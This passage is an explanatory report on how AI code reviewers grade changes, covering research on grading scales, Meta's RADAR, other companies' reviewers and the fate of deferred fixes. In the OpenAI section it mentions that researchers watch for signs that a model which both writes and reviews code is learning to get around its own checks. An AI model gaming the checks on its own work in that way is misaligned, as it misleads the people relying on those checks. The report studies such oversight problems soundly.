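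One response is to replace grades with more yes/no questions. Instead of rating the endpoint's security from 1 to 5, the reviewer would answer whether the code caps requests per caller, whether the cap applies before the server contacts the bank, and whether a test covers the cap. A developer can check each answer by looking at the code. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work by Mallinar and colleagues in which splitting graded rubrics this way significantly improved agreement between raters. It also describes HealthBench, a medical benchmark with 48,562 yes/no criteria written by physicians. Ordinary code can still combine the answers into one of several verdicts, for example by failing any change with a "no" on a security question, but the checklist will miss problems that its questions don't cover.

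Yes/no answers also hide how badly something failed. Suppose the shop's coding agent used to submit rate limits that worked on one server but not across several, and now submits none at all. Both get a "no", so the pass rate stays the same while the code gets worse. Cole (2026) analyses this problem in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, for AI judges whose scores are used as rewards to train other models. If every score behind the verdicts moves proportionally further from the pass mark, no verdict changes. A third grade adds a second boundary, which some scores will cross. Cole constructed 14 such changes from real scores on maths and science answers, and all 14 showed up with three grades but not with pass/fail verdicts. With 1,024 answers, an idealised statistical test would detect scores moving 50% further from the pass mark at least 96.5% of the time.

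These changes were calculated, not observed in training, and the theorem assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Cole also shows that no scale, however fine, can separate a real improvement from answers that merely look better on every criterion. The argument therefore supports a third grade mainly for tracking trends over many reviews, and less for making a single verdict more accurate. Cole recommends asking whether each criterion is fully, partially or not met, which can be done with a checklist. A reasonable compromise would be to use yes/no questions by default and add "partially" only where someone can write down what it means, as with a rate limit that works on a single server.

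### What "uncertain" meant in MathlibPR

Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MATHLIBPR*, tested a third answer on real pull requests to Mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The benchmark contains 15,895 versions of proposed changes, all of which pass the automated build. Maintainers accepted 11,409 of them and either sent back the other 4,486 for revision or never merged them. An AI reviewer answers "merge-ready", "not merge-ready" or "uncertain", and gives a readiness score. "Uncertain" is closer to an escalation than to a conditional pass, since the reviewer declines to decide.

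With the fullest information available, the AI reviewers differed widely in how often they chose "uncertain". Qwen3-8B chose it for 48.7% of versions and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model for 21.9%. Two coding agents, which could also look through the repository, reviewed a smaller set of 500 accepted and 500 unaccepted versions. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, chose "uncertain" for 17.3% of these, and Codex, running GPT-5.4, for 4.1%.

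The scores ranked the versions poorly. AUROC was 48% for Qwen and 52% for DeepSeek, so neither did meaningfully better than guessing. Codex reached 61% and Claude Code 66%, but Claude Code's figure excludes the 44% of its reviews that were malformed or too slow. When Xie and colleagues also compared earlier and final versions of the same pull request, DeepSeek scored the accepted version higher only about 51% of the time.

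For Codex, the published totals are enough to work out how often each verdict went to a version that the maintainers had accepted:

| Codex's verdict | Number of versions | Share accepted by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Merge-ready | 875 | 53% |
| Uncertain | 41 | about 40% |
| Not merge-ready | 83 | 28% |

The grades are in the right order, but 41 cases are too few to show that "uncertain" differs from the grade above or below it. A "merge-ready" verdict gave a maintainer very little information, since half of all the versions in this set were accepted ones.

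Qwen's "uncertain" verdict was uninformative. About 72% of the versions it called merge-ready were accepted ones, the same share as in the whole benchmark. Nearly all its other verdicts were "uncertain", and about 72% of those versions were accepted ones too. A team that sent the "uncertain" versions to human reviewers would be sending half its queue, and would find no more problems than if it had picked that half at random.

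Some of the uncertainty came from what the reviewers could see. When DeepSeek and Qwen answered "uncertain", they mostly raised concerns about documentation, which is visible in the changed lines. The agents more often mentioned naming and imports, which are easier to judge with the surrounding code. So before escalating an uncertain case, a team might check whether the reviewer lacked a file it needed.

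Newer models may well do better. The labels are also imperfect, because maintainers sometimes close a pull request for reasons unrelated to the code. However, excluding unmerged pull requests changed the main results by less than one percentage point.

### Crowded middles and drifting severities

Human raters often avoid the ends of a scale, and language models can do the same. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) asked models to score 597 drawings of clocks from 0 to 5, as clinicians do when screening for cognitive impairment. GPT-5 was within one point of the correct score 92% of the time, but it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 5 to only 22 of the 100 that deserved a 5. It also gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4, so a 5 from GPT-5 did not indicate that a drawing was better than a 4. Showing the model 30 scored examples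 raised its accuracy on the best drawings from 22% to 52%, but only from 35% to 41% on the worst. A code reviewer that behaved this way would label some critical bugs as merely major, and a gate that blocks only critical bugs would let them through.

An automated labeller can agree well with a person overall and still be unreliable on one grade. In *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026), a person checked 120 severity labels, from 1 to 5, that an automated labeller had assigned. Kappa was 0.80, and the person accepted 97% to 98% of the 1s and 5s. But they changed 15 of the 19 labels of 4, raising eight to 5 and lowering seven, so a team that treated every 4 as urgent would have underrated some cases and overrated others.

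Severity labels also vary between runs. When *Catching UX Flaws in Code* (2025) used a model to look for usability problems, the model's severity ratings varied more from one run to the next than its decisions about whether a problem existed.

Human ratings are not a firm standard to measure against, either. The usual severity score for software vulnerabilities is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A rater answers eight questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the vulnerability over a network, and a formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10 and a label from "None" to "Critical". In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 users of CVSS version 3.1 to rate common vulnerabilities. The raters split about 60 to 40 on whether an attack could affect components beyond the vulnerable one, and they did so for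 every vulnerability examined for this question. One participant admitted to arbitrarily choosing an answer that forced the score down to "Low".

Nine months later, 59 of the original raters scored two of the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% changed the severity label of at least one. Of the 118 individual ratings, 51 (43%) changed label. In the original survey, raters with more years of CVSS experience did no better, but those who consulted the official documents did. An AI reviewer that matched one of these experts 60% of the time might therefore agree with that expert about as often as the expert's own later ratings do. A team should find out how often its own engineers agree with each other before it blames the model for disagreeing with them.

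Even a perfectly consistent CVSS score would not be enough to decide a verdict. FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says the system measures severity, not risk, and the base score does not reflect where the software runs.

### Which grades to keep

A separate grade is worth having if it leads to a different action and predicts a different outcome. If "major" and "critical" findings both block a merge and go to the same developer with the same deadline, the team can combine the two grades.

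Checking the second condition takes a lot of data. With the costs in the earlier payment example, work that gets a pass should turn out faulty less than 2.9% of the time, and work that gets a conditional pass between 2.9% and 20% of the time. Even if a team checked 100 passed changes and found no faults, the true rate could still be about 3%. Telling a 10% fault rate from a 20% one takes roughly 200 cases in each grade, so a small team is unlikely to be able to justify a seven-point scale.

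Acting on the verdicts can also distort the evidence, because if a "fail" always blocks the merge, nobody learns whether the change would have caused trouble. The team can avoid this by recording the AI reviewer's grades for a few months without acting on them, while its existing review process decides what to merge. Engineers can then examine a random sample of changes from each grade, including those that never went live.

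How good a reviewer looks also depends on the outcome used to measure it. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models search 20 code repositories for bugs. Separate AI judges, which the researchers checked against a human grader, rated about 85% of the sampled findings valid. But for every model, fewer than 9% of findings matched a bug that the maintainers fixed in the following 18 months. The two figures don't conflict, since maintainers may not know about a bug or may have other priorities.

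PROBE also suggests a way to grade findings by how many repeated runs report them, without asking a model for a severity. Only 57% of the findings from one run of GPT-5.6 Luna came up again in another run. Findings that appeared in all ten runs matched a later fix 10.5% of the time, compared with about 7% for findings from a typical single run. The difference is real but small, and a team would have to decide whether it justifies paying for nine more runs.

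## What verdicts do AI code reviewers give today?

The AI reviewers that large software companies use give only a few grades, and the companies use these grades differently. Some merge a change based on its grade, while others only show the findings to a developer. Meta has published a detailed account of a system that can merge changes by itself. One of the system's verdicts postpones human review until after the merge.

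### How RADAR sorts changes

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that diffs per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year, with AI agents responsible for more than 80% of the rise, while the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which lets low-risk changes merge without waiting for a person and sends the rest to human reviewers. PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library, now has its own version called GreenLight, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

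For a change that a person wrote, RADAR works in four steps:

1. Fixed rules check the author and the files. The author must have a suitable job, or more than ten changes in the past year, and needs an on-call rotation to handle problems. RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under US financial-reporting law, and anything a reviewer has already rejected.
2. A risk model scores how likely the change is to cause a production incident, meaning a failure in the live service. By default, only the safest 5% of changes qualify.
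3. An AI reviewer reads the code. It must report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing dead code or adding tests. A single sign of risk, such as a bug or an exposed password, disqualifies the change.
4. Automated checks, which follow fixed rules and involve no AI judgement, must pass before the change lands (Meta's word for merging).

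A change that fails any step goes to a person. The payment endpoint would probably go to a person even with a rate limit, because it adds new behaviour and may well fall under the financial-reporting rules.

Changes from bots follow other paths. If an ordinary script makes the same mechanical edit everywhere, engineers vet the script once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI review. A script that uses a language model is not exempt, because its output varies. Meta's coding agent RACER works from runbooks, which are standing instructions for one kind of job. Before RADAR will land a runbook's changes, the runbook needs a 60-day record with no production incidents, few reverts (merged changes that engineers later undid) and few human rejections. Identical edits from two runbooks can therefore get different treatment. An approved bot change waits for a set time before it lands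 so that a person can still reject it, but human review isn't required.

The risk score comes from a version of Meta's language model Llama. According to Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, engineers trained the model to write a 0 or a 1 after each change, and the score is based on the probabilities it gives to those two answers. Meta (2025) describes an early use of the score during code freezes, sensitive periods when some teams had stopped merging altogether. During one major event in 2024, engineers merged more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have held back.

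RADAR's thresholds are percentiles, so they limit a change's risk relative to other changes. Runbooks on an approved list can land changes from the safest 50%, and most other bots from the safest 20%. If AI agents made all of Meta's code riskier, a percentile recalculated from recent changes would still admit the same share, while a threshold on the probability of a fault, like the 2.9% in the payment example, would admit fewer. Each organisation within Meta can also choose its own threshold, and one has set its threshold for bots so loosely that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer instead. How well that works depends on the AI reviewer's confidence ratings, but Adams and colleagues don't report whether changes rated 8 caused more problems than those rated 9 or 10.

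### Merge now, review later

A human-written change that enters RADAR has three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | When can the author merge? | When does a person review the change? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | After a colleague approves | Before the merge |
| RADAR Verification | Immediately | After the merge |
| RADAR Approval | Immediately | Never |

A change that passes all the checks gets Verification. RADAR then applies stricter criteria, and a change that also meets those gets Approval, which cancels the later review. The author can always wait for an ordinary review instead.

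Verification is a conditional pass that defers the human review. In the payment example, the reviewer had found a problem and the developer promised to fix it. Under Verification, the AI reviewer has found nothing wrong, since any sign of risk would have stopped the change. The code is already running, but a colleague still has to look for problems the AI missed.

As in the payment calculation, the least suspicious work gets a pass, the next group gets a conditional pass, and the rest goes to a person first. But a promise to review code protects less than a promise to repair it. If a tenth of the harm comes before the review and a fifth of the reviews never happen, the share of the harm that a conditional pass fails to prevent, k, is 0.28 when every review catches the fault and 0.64 when reviewers miss half of all faults. With the costs in the payment calculation, a conditional pass is never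 the best choice once k reaches 0.78.

Adams and colleagues measure volume, speed, reverts and incidents, but they don't report how many of the deferred reviews took place, how long they took or what they found. Some may never have happened, because reviewers at Meta were already falling behind and an author whose change has landed has less reason to chase a colleague for a review. Without the completion rate, nobody outside Meta can tell how often Verification works as a conditional pass rather than a plain pass.

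### One fiftieth of the incidents

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them, or 62%. RADAR-reviewed changes had one third the revert rate and one fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

RADAR selects the changes that are least likely to cause trouble, so these ratios don't show that it makes code safer than human review does. The risk score alone could produce a large gap. Adams and colleagues illustrate its performance with an example in which the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. The incident rate would then be six times the average in that tenth and 0.44 times the average in the rest, a 13.5-fold difference before RADAR has reviewed anything. RADAR usually draws on a safer group than the bottom 90% and leaves out sensitive code, so selection could explain much of the fiftyfold difference, perhaps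 all of it. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not causal.

The counting method may also make RADAR look slightly better than it is. The denominator for the rates includes about 204,000 changes that RADAR reviewed but didn't land. If none of those ever merged, the incident rate per landed change would be 1.6 times as high, but still only about one thirty-first of the rate for other changes.

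A footnote gives some more direct evidence. Specialists at Meta examined all the production incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. But they were judging in hindsight, and Adams and colleagues don't say how many incidents there were.

During the rollout, Meta relaxed the risk threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile. Adams and colleagues report that RADAR then approved 60.31% of eligible changes, without giving the earlier rate, and conclude that safety did not suffer. But their safety figures combine all 535,290 changes. Measuring the new threshold's effect would require a separate incident rate for changes between the two percentiles, which the old threshold excluded. Suppose changes below the 25th percentile caused one incident per 100,000 and those between the two percentiles caused three. An equal mix would cause two per 100,000,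 which could still be far below the rate for the rest of Meta's code even though the added changes were three times as risky.

RADAR seems to save time. Adams and colleagues report that median review time fell by 35%. They also report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which can't be literally true because a duration can't fall by more than 100%. They probably mean that human-reviewed changes take several times as long to close.

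A fair safety test would take changes that RADAR is ready to land, send a random half to human reviewers and compare the results. Meta has run a randomised trial at the other end of the risk scale, in which Paraspatki and colleagues studied more than 15,000 changes from the riskiest 5%. Some got an additional recommended reviewer, and a warning appeared if the author tried to merge without resolving the risk. The author could resolve the risk by getting that reviewer's approval or adding a way to switch the change off safely, or bypass the warning by giving a reason.

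The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56%, while review time rose by only 0.45%. Because the extra reviewer was assigned at random, the trial can support a causal claim, unlike the RADAR ratios. However, the trial measured improvement using the model's own risk score, and a lower score doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents.

### Labels that block nothing

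Anthropic's Code Review labels each finding Important, Nit or Pre-existing, but its check always returns a neutral result, so the labels don't block merges on their own. According to Anthropic's documentation, the check's output ends with a machine-readable count of findings under each label. A team can use that count to block any merge with at least one Important finding.

The check also ends as neutral when the reviewer crashes or times out, so a gate that blocks only on an Important finding would let an unreviewed change through. The gate should also block when the counts are missing.

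The team can also redefine the labels in a repository file called REVIEW.md, which the reviewing agents treat as their highest-priority instructions. Anthropic's sample file reserves Important for findings that would break behaviour, leak data or block a rollback. The missing rate limit doesn't obviously do any of these, since the endpoint works as intended and the thieves already have the card numbers. The reviewer might therefore call it a Nit, and a gate that counts Important findings would then let the payment endpoint go live.

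Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, part of a training course, assigns these decisions to the customer's tech lead, who writes REVIEW.md and decides when a person must approve. Many teams may not have done this work. In the survey Kerner reported, only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

When it launched the product in March 2026, Anthropic reported that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%. Engineers had marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true error rate is probably higher, because that figure leaves out wrong comments that engineers ignored.

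Code Review has since left preview. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* (2026) also announced Claude Approvals, a separate product that can approve changes under a policy the customer writes. The announcement reports that merged pull requests on Anthropic's Claude Code team more than doubled between June and September, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%. Claude's review was only one layer of the team's process, so the drop may have had other causes. Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026) says the team aims to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing reverts or incidents.

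### Why OpenAI accepts some missed bugs

OpenAI's reviewer, part of its coding tool Codex, also reports its findings as comments. OpenAI trained it to raise few false alarms, even if that means missing some bugs. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers bypass slow or noisy tools, which then catch nothing.

They aim for comments with a high expected value. This is the chance that the comment is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage from a false alarm. If S is the saving, V the cost of checking and F the damage from a false alarm, a comment is worth making when its probability of being correct is above

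(V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose a developer needs 5 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm does damage worth another 10 minutes. If a bug would take an hour to sort out later, the reviewer should report it when it is more than 21% sure. A typo that would waste four minutes is never worth a comment, even if the reviewer is certain. A missing rate limit that would do the shop 1,000 minutes' worth of damage is worth reporting at a probability of 1.5%.

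For serious faults, the formula can therefore favour reporting weak suspicions. The argument for restraint depends largely on F, which has to include the trust developers lose with each false alarm, and that loss is hard to measure. Trębacz and colleagues describe their own balance as an "opinionated guess" and let teams adjust it through written instructions.

OpenAI sets the opposite priority for the automated checks it uses to train models that write code. These should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise more false alarms. An AI reviewer for developers also has to work out what the author intended, often from incomplete specifications, whereas a training check can have extra information about the task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single system for both jobs could fail at both.

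In use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for human-written pull requests. A separate figure for the share of comments that led to changes in OpenAI's engineering work is 52.7%. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and over 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

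None of these figures measures the share of comments that were right. An author may ignore a correct comment about a small problem, or accept a wrong one to get the change merged. The figures also leave out bugs the reviewer never mentioned, which are the main drawback of tuning it this way. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on bugs that people had already confirmed, and it found a large share of them even with little compute. With less compute, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. This matters because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, and Trębacz and colleagues say they watch for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks.

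They also call over-reliance a serious risk, since teams might treat a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe. Suppose a tenth of a team's changes are faulty and the reviewer catches half of those. Even if it never raises a false alarm, a change that gets no comments still has about a 5% chance of being faulty. In the payment example, a plain pass was the cheapest verdict only when that chance was below 2.9%.

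OpenAI may have since given AI review more power. Four Signals' *OpenAI gave an AI the power to block its own engineers’ code* (2026) cites a September report that an AI can now block changes by the company's engineers.

### Approved with comments

Cloudflare, which runs network and security services for websites, has one of the most explicit sets of verdicts. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a system in which up to seven specialised AI reviewers label their findings critical, warning or suggestion. A coordinating agent then removes duplicates, drops doubtful findings and uses a fixed rubric to choose a verdict.

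| What the review found | Verdict | Effect on the merge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or trivial suggestions | Approved | The system approves |
| Suggestions only, or some warnings but no production risk | Approved with comments | The system approves |
| Several warnings that suggest a pattern of risk | Minor issues | The system withdraws any earlier approval of its own |
| A critical problem or a risk to production | Significant concerns | The system blocks the merge |

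"Approved with comments" is closer to a pass with advice than to a conditional pass, because the rubric doesn't require anyone to act on the comments. In Cloudflare's system, a developer can close a finding just by replying that they have seen it or don't intend to fix it.

Cloudflare deliberately leans towards approval, so a single warning in otherwise clean code doesn't block a merge. It defines a critical finding as one that will cause an outage or that an attacker can exploit, and a warning as a measurable regression or a concrete risk. The missing rate limit could reasonably get either label. If the AI reviewer labels it critical, the system blocks the payment endpoint, but if the label is "warning", the coordinator may approve the endpoint with a comment. Severity labels can vary between runs, so the same code might get either verdict.

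Among the findings that Cloudflare breaks down by reviewer, about 5% were critical, 40% were warnings and 55% were suggestions. A human reviewer can override the system by commenting "break glass", which happened on 288 of 48,095 merge requests (GitLab's name for pull requests) in the first month, or 0.6%. That figure, which Cloudflare is proud of, is hard to interpret without knowing how many merge requests the system blocked. If it blocked 1% of them, people overrode more than half of the blocks, but if it blocked 10%, they overrode only about 6%. Developers may also have avoided some overrides by replying "won't fix".

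### Model, code or customer

Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses a simpler scheme, described in *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A language model labels each change HIGH or LOW risk. Changes to payments, authentication or security count as HIGH and always need a human reviewer, while LOW changes can qualify for automatic approval. The payment endpoint would go to a human reviewer even if the model missed the lack of a rate limit, as long as it recognised that the change involved payments.

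The five designs put the decision in different places.

| System | What the AI provides | What decides whether the change can merge |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's RADAR | A risk score and an accept-or-reject judgement | Fixed rules, with thresholds that each organisation can set |
| Cloudflare | Findings, severities and a verdict | A fixed action for each verdict, unless a person overrides it |
| Vercel | A HIGH or LOW risk label | A fixed rule that sends every HIGH change to a person |
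| Anthropic's Code Review | Labelled findings | The customer's own gate or reviewers |
| OpenAI's reviewer, as of December 2025 | Comments | The people who review and merge the change |

Fixed code applies the same rule every time, but it can't correct a bad input. Cloudflare's rubric always blocks a critical finding, but a model decides whether the finding is critical. The coordinator also has to judge whether several warnings form "a risk pattern", so much of the decision remains with the model. Under Vercel's rule, the model has to recognise that a change touches payments, which is usually easier than judging whether the payment code is safe. However, people then have to read every change to the payment code, including the harmless ones.

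RADAR comes closest to the design that Kudum and colleagues' experiments support, where a model estimates the risk and ordinary code applies the threshold. If Meta wants to be more cautious about incidents, an engineer can lower a percentile threshold without changing the risk model or its instructions. RADAR's AI reviewer is a partial exception because it decides for itself what counts as safe.

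Leaving the decision to the customer has an advantage, because a shop knows whether its payment server is open to the internet and how much fraud it can absorb, and a general-purpose reviewer may not. But a customer who never builds a gate gets a list of problems and nothing to stop someone merging anyway. Customers who do adjust the reviewer often do so through written instructions in REVIEW.md or the equivalent file for Codex. Those instructions can put information about the consequences of mistakes back into the prompt, where Kudum and colleagues found that it can distort a model's estimate of the risk. It would be safer to use the file to describe what each label means, and keep the rule about which labels block a merge in the gate's code.

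## What becomes of fixes that are put off?

When a change merges with an open comment or a follow-up ticket, the fix gets made only if someone comes back to it. Few companies publish how often anyone does. Most of the evidence comes from research on technical debt, which is what software engineers call shortcuts that save time now but create work later.

### Principal and interest

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison with debt in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), which describes a program for managing short-term investments that a small team grew from a working prototype. The first version of a feature often worked well enough for customers but was awkward to build on. Cunningham compared shipping it to borrowing: "A little debt speeds development so long as it is paid back promptly." The principal is the rewrite the team still owes, and the interest is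 the extra time programmers spend working with code that isn't quite right. Cunningham warned that enough interest could bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill.

Cunningham was not against borrowing, because the alternative was to work out the whole program in detail before writing any of it, and the financial market the team served changed too quickly for that.

The comparison with debt fits a tangled function much better than it fits the missing rate limit on the shop's payment endpoint. The interest on tangled code is the extra work it causes when programmers work on it, so a tangle that nobody touches accrues almost none. The endpoint is exposed whether or not anyone edits it. Leaving out the limit is more like driving without insurance, because the shop may lose nothing for eleven months and then lose a year's profit in a night. Unlike a borrower, who knows the interest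 rate, the shop has no regular measure of its fraud risk, and part of the loss falls on cardholders who never agreed to take that risk.

The comparison can mislead even for ordinary debt. Martin Fowler's *Technical Debt* points out that cutting corners on design speeds up delivery only until the poor design wastes more time than it saved, which happens within weeks rather than months.

### The same warnings, before and after the merge

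*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook, now Meta, launched Infer, a static analysis tool (a program that looks for bugs in code without running it). At first, Infer ran every night on the whole Facebook app for Android. The Infer team went through the resulting list of problems and assigned 20 to 30 of them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than a fifth of the warnings were false alarms. The team then had Infer comment on proposed changes during code review, and the fix rate rose to over 70%, with the same analysis and the same rate of false alarms.

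This didn't surprise the developers. A developer who gets a warning about last month's code has to stop their current work and recall the old problem, whereas an author in the middle of a review already has the code in mind. Each bug on the nightly list also had to reach the right person, who might have moved to other work or left the company.

This was not a controlled experiment. The first group was tiny, and the warnings differed in more than timing, since the nightly run covered old code while Infer's review comments normally cover only problems that the change introduces. A deferred finding probably falls between the two cases. It reached the right person during review, the developer who wrote the code, but by the following week that developer is working on something else. The ticket also competes with other tasks. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) says that one engineer can easily have hundreds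 waiting, and that less important signals can drown out a very important one.

Lists of deferred fixes can still work if someone is responsible for them. Facebook's security engineers search and sort the alarms from a second tool, Zoncolan, and create a task for the product team when an alarm is serious enough. Distefano and colleagues report that people act on more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports. But creating a task can count as acting on a report, so this figure is not the share of problems that were fixed.

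### What became of the TODO comments

Programmers often note their own shortcuts in the code, with comments such as "TODO: check for null". Researchers call these shortcuts self-admitted technical debt. The comments are the best long-running record of problems that somebody wrote down and left for later, although most of them involved no reviewer and no promise to fix the problem.

Early results look encouraging. In *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (2017), Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues followed comments admitting technical debt in five open-source projects. Developers removed most of these comments, usually their own, and the median comment lasted about 18 to 172 days, depending on the project. *An Exploratory Study on the Introduction and Removal of Different Types* (2021) reports that study's average removal rate as 74.4% and cites a larger study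 by Bavota and Russo that found about 57%.

But deleting a comment doesn't repair the code below it. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, went back to the same five projects and checked what happened to methods (named blocks of code) when their comments disappeared.

| What developers did to the method | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
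| Changed it | 779 | 46% |
| Deleted it, or the whole class containing it | 736 | 44% |
| Left it unchanged | 176 | 10% |

The deleted code can no longer cause harm, so those cases count as closed for safety purposes. But the problem usually disappeared because the project had changed, at a time unrelated to how dangerous the problem was. Some of the unchanged methods no longer had a problem because a developer had already solved it elsewhere, and in others the developers had decided to accept it. Commit messages (the notes that developers attach to their changes) acknowledged only about 8% of the removals, so anyone reading the history later would struggle to tell whether developers had fixed a problem or left it unfixed.

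The five projects had 3,727 of these comments, and 779 is 21% of that. The true share that ended with a code change is somewhat higher, because Zampetti and colleagues left out comments about whole files, but it is far below 74%. Not every change to a method is a repair, either. *Wait For It* (2019), which also examined removals by hand, found 166 commits that didn't fix the problem the comment described.

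Recent studies suggest that these notes still last a long time. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (2026) compared projects built around language models with other machine-learning projects and with ordinary software. Across the three groups, developers removed 49% to 56% of the comments, and median survival ranged from 401 to 776 days. They removed the first such comment in a file less than 5% of the time, which the study attributes to early shortcuts becoming too hard to undo once other code depends on them. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software* (2026) found that comments in research software were less likely to be removed than those in other open-source projects, and lasted longer.

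Even real repairs often lack a test to keep them in place. Yoshimoto and Horikawa (2026), in *Is Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tested?*, studied 5,175 removals in eight Java projects and found that only 3.4% of the commits added a test for the problem the comment described. If a developer adds the rate limit without a test, a later change can remove it without warning.

Developers may fix problems more reliably when they record them in an issue tracker. Li, Soliman and Avgeriou (2020), in *Identification and Remediation of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Issue Trackers*, read 500 issues from two projects and found 152 admissions of debt. Developers had removed most of this debt, in a median time of 25 hours and a mean of 872 hours, or about five weeks. This is encouraging for conditional passes, because a follow-up ticket is more like these entries than like a TODO comment. However, the study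 covers only two projects, and some of the fast repairs may have been part of work already under way.

### Problems in AI-written code

Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, traced what happens to problems in AI-written code after the code enters a project. They collected 302,600 commits by five AI coding assistants in 6,299 public repositories, ran static analysis on the code before and after each commit, and looked for each new problem in the latest version of the project. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 22.7% were still there.

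| Age of the problem | Still present |
|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The share doesn't fall with age, as we would expect if developers steadily worked through old problems. This may be because developers fix most problems soon after the merge or not at all. But the rows cover different commits from different months, so they can't show how a single batch of problems aged.

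The 22.7% also doesn't measure how often developers fail to make repairs they promised. Nearly nine in ten of the problems were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain without breaking it. In many cases nobody may have noticed the problem, let alone agreed to fix it. When Liu and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that about 14% of the reported problems were false alarms, which developers have no reason to repair. However, a problem counted as resolved even if somebody had simply deleted or rewritten the file, so developers deliberately repaired fewer than 77% of the problems. Liu and colleagues did not compare these results with human-written code.

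AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. One of these security problems resembles the missing rate limit. In December 2024, the coding agent Devin added a web request with no timeout to a search tool, so the program could wait forever if the server never answered. The request still had no timeout in the latest version that Liu and colleagues examined.

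Studies comparing AI-written and human-written code disagree about which needs more maintenance. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that bug fixes changed 4.0% of agent-written lines within 180 days of merging, against 2.7% of human-written lines, and that people made more than half of those fixes. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that developers changed AI-generated files less often than human-written ones. Most changes to the AI-generated files added features, and people did about 83% of the work. The paper suggests that the code may be stable, or that developers may avoid it because they find it hard to understand. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that such results depend heavily on measurement choices, such as whether researchers count lines, files or pull requests. A high rate of bug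 fixes can also result from either worse code or a team that repairs more of its faults.

Developers sometimes put off checking code as well as fixing it. *TODO* (2026) examined 81 code comments that mentioned both an AI tool and a shortcut, and 17 were about postponed or unfinished testing. One read "TODO: test this Copilot generated code". Until that code is tested, the developer doesn't know what they have deferred, which could be anything from nothing to a serious bug.

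### Interest, measured in tokens

Cunningham measured the interest on deferred fixes in programmers' time. When an AI system reviews the code, part of that interest is paid in money, because providers charge by the token (a fragment of text that a model reads or writes). Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, tested whether poor code increases this cost. They took 465 merged pull requests by coding agents, from 246 repositories, and scored the files involved with CodeHealth, a commercial measure of maintainability that runs from 1 to 10. Four AI reviewers then read each pull request, one each for security, performance, design and logic, and a fifth agent tried to fix the problems they reported. The researchers ran the whole process with each of three language models.

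For changes of the same size, each additional point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5% to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. The typical pull request scored 2.8 in the unhealthy group and 9.7 in the healthy group. That difference corresponds to 22% to 35% fewer tokens, or about 91,000 fewer per pull request with Claude Sonnet 5 and 360,000 fewer with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A team with unhealthy code uses the extra tokens again at every review.

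Reviewers used more tokens on unhealthy code, taking more steps and reading more text, but wrote about the same number of comments. The fixing agent didn't reduce the technical debt either, since the median CodeHealth score was the same after its repairs as before, though nobody had asked it to raise the score.

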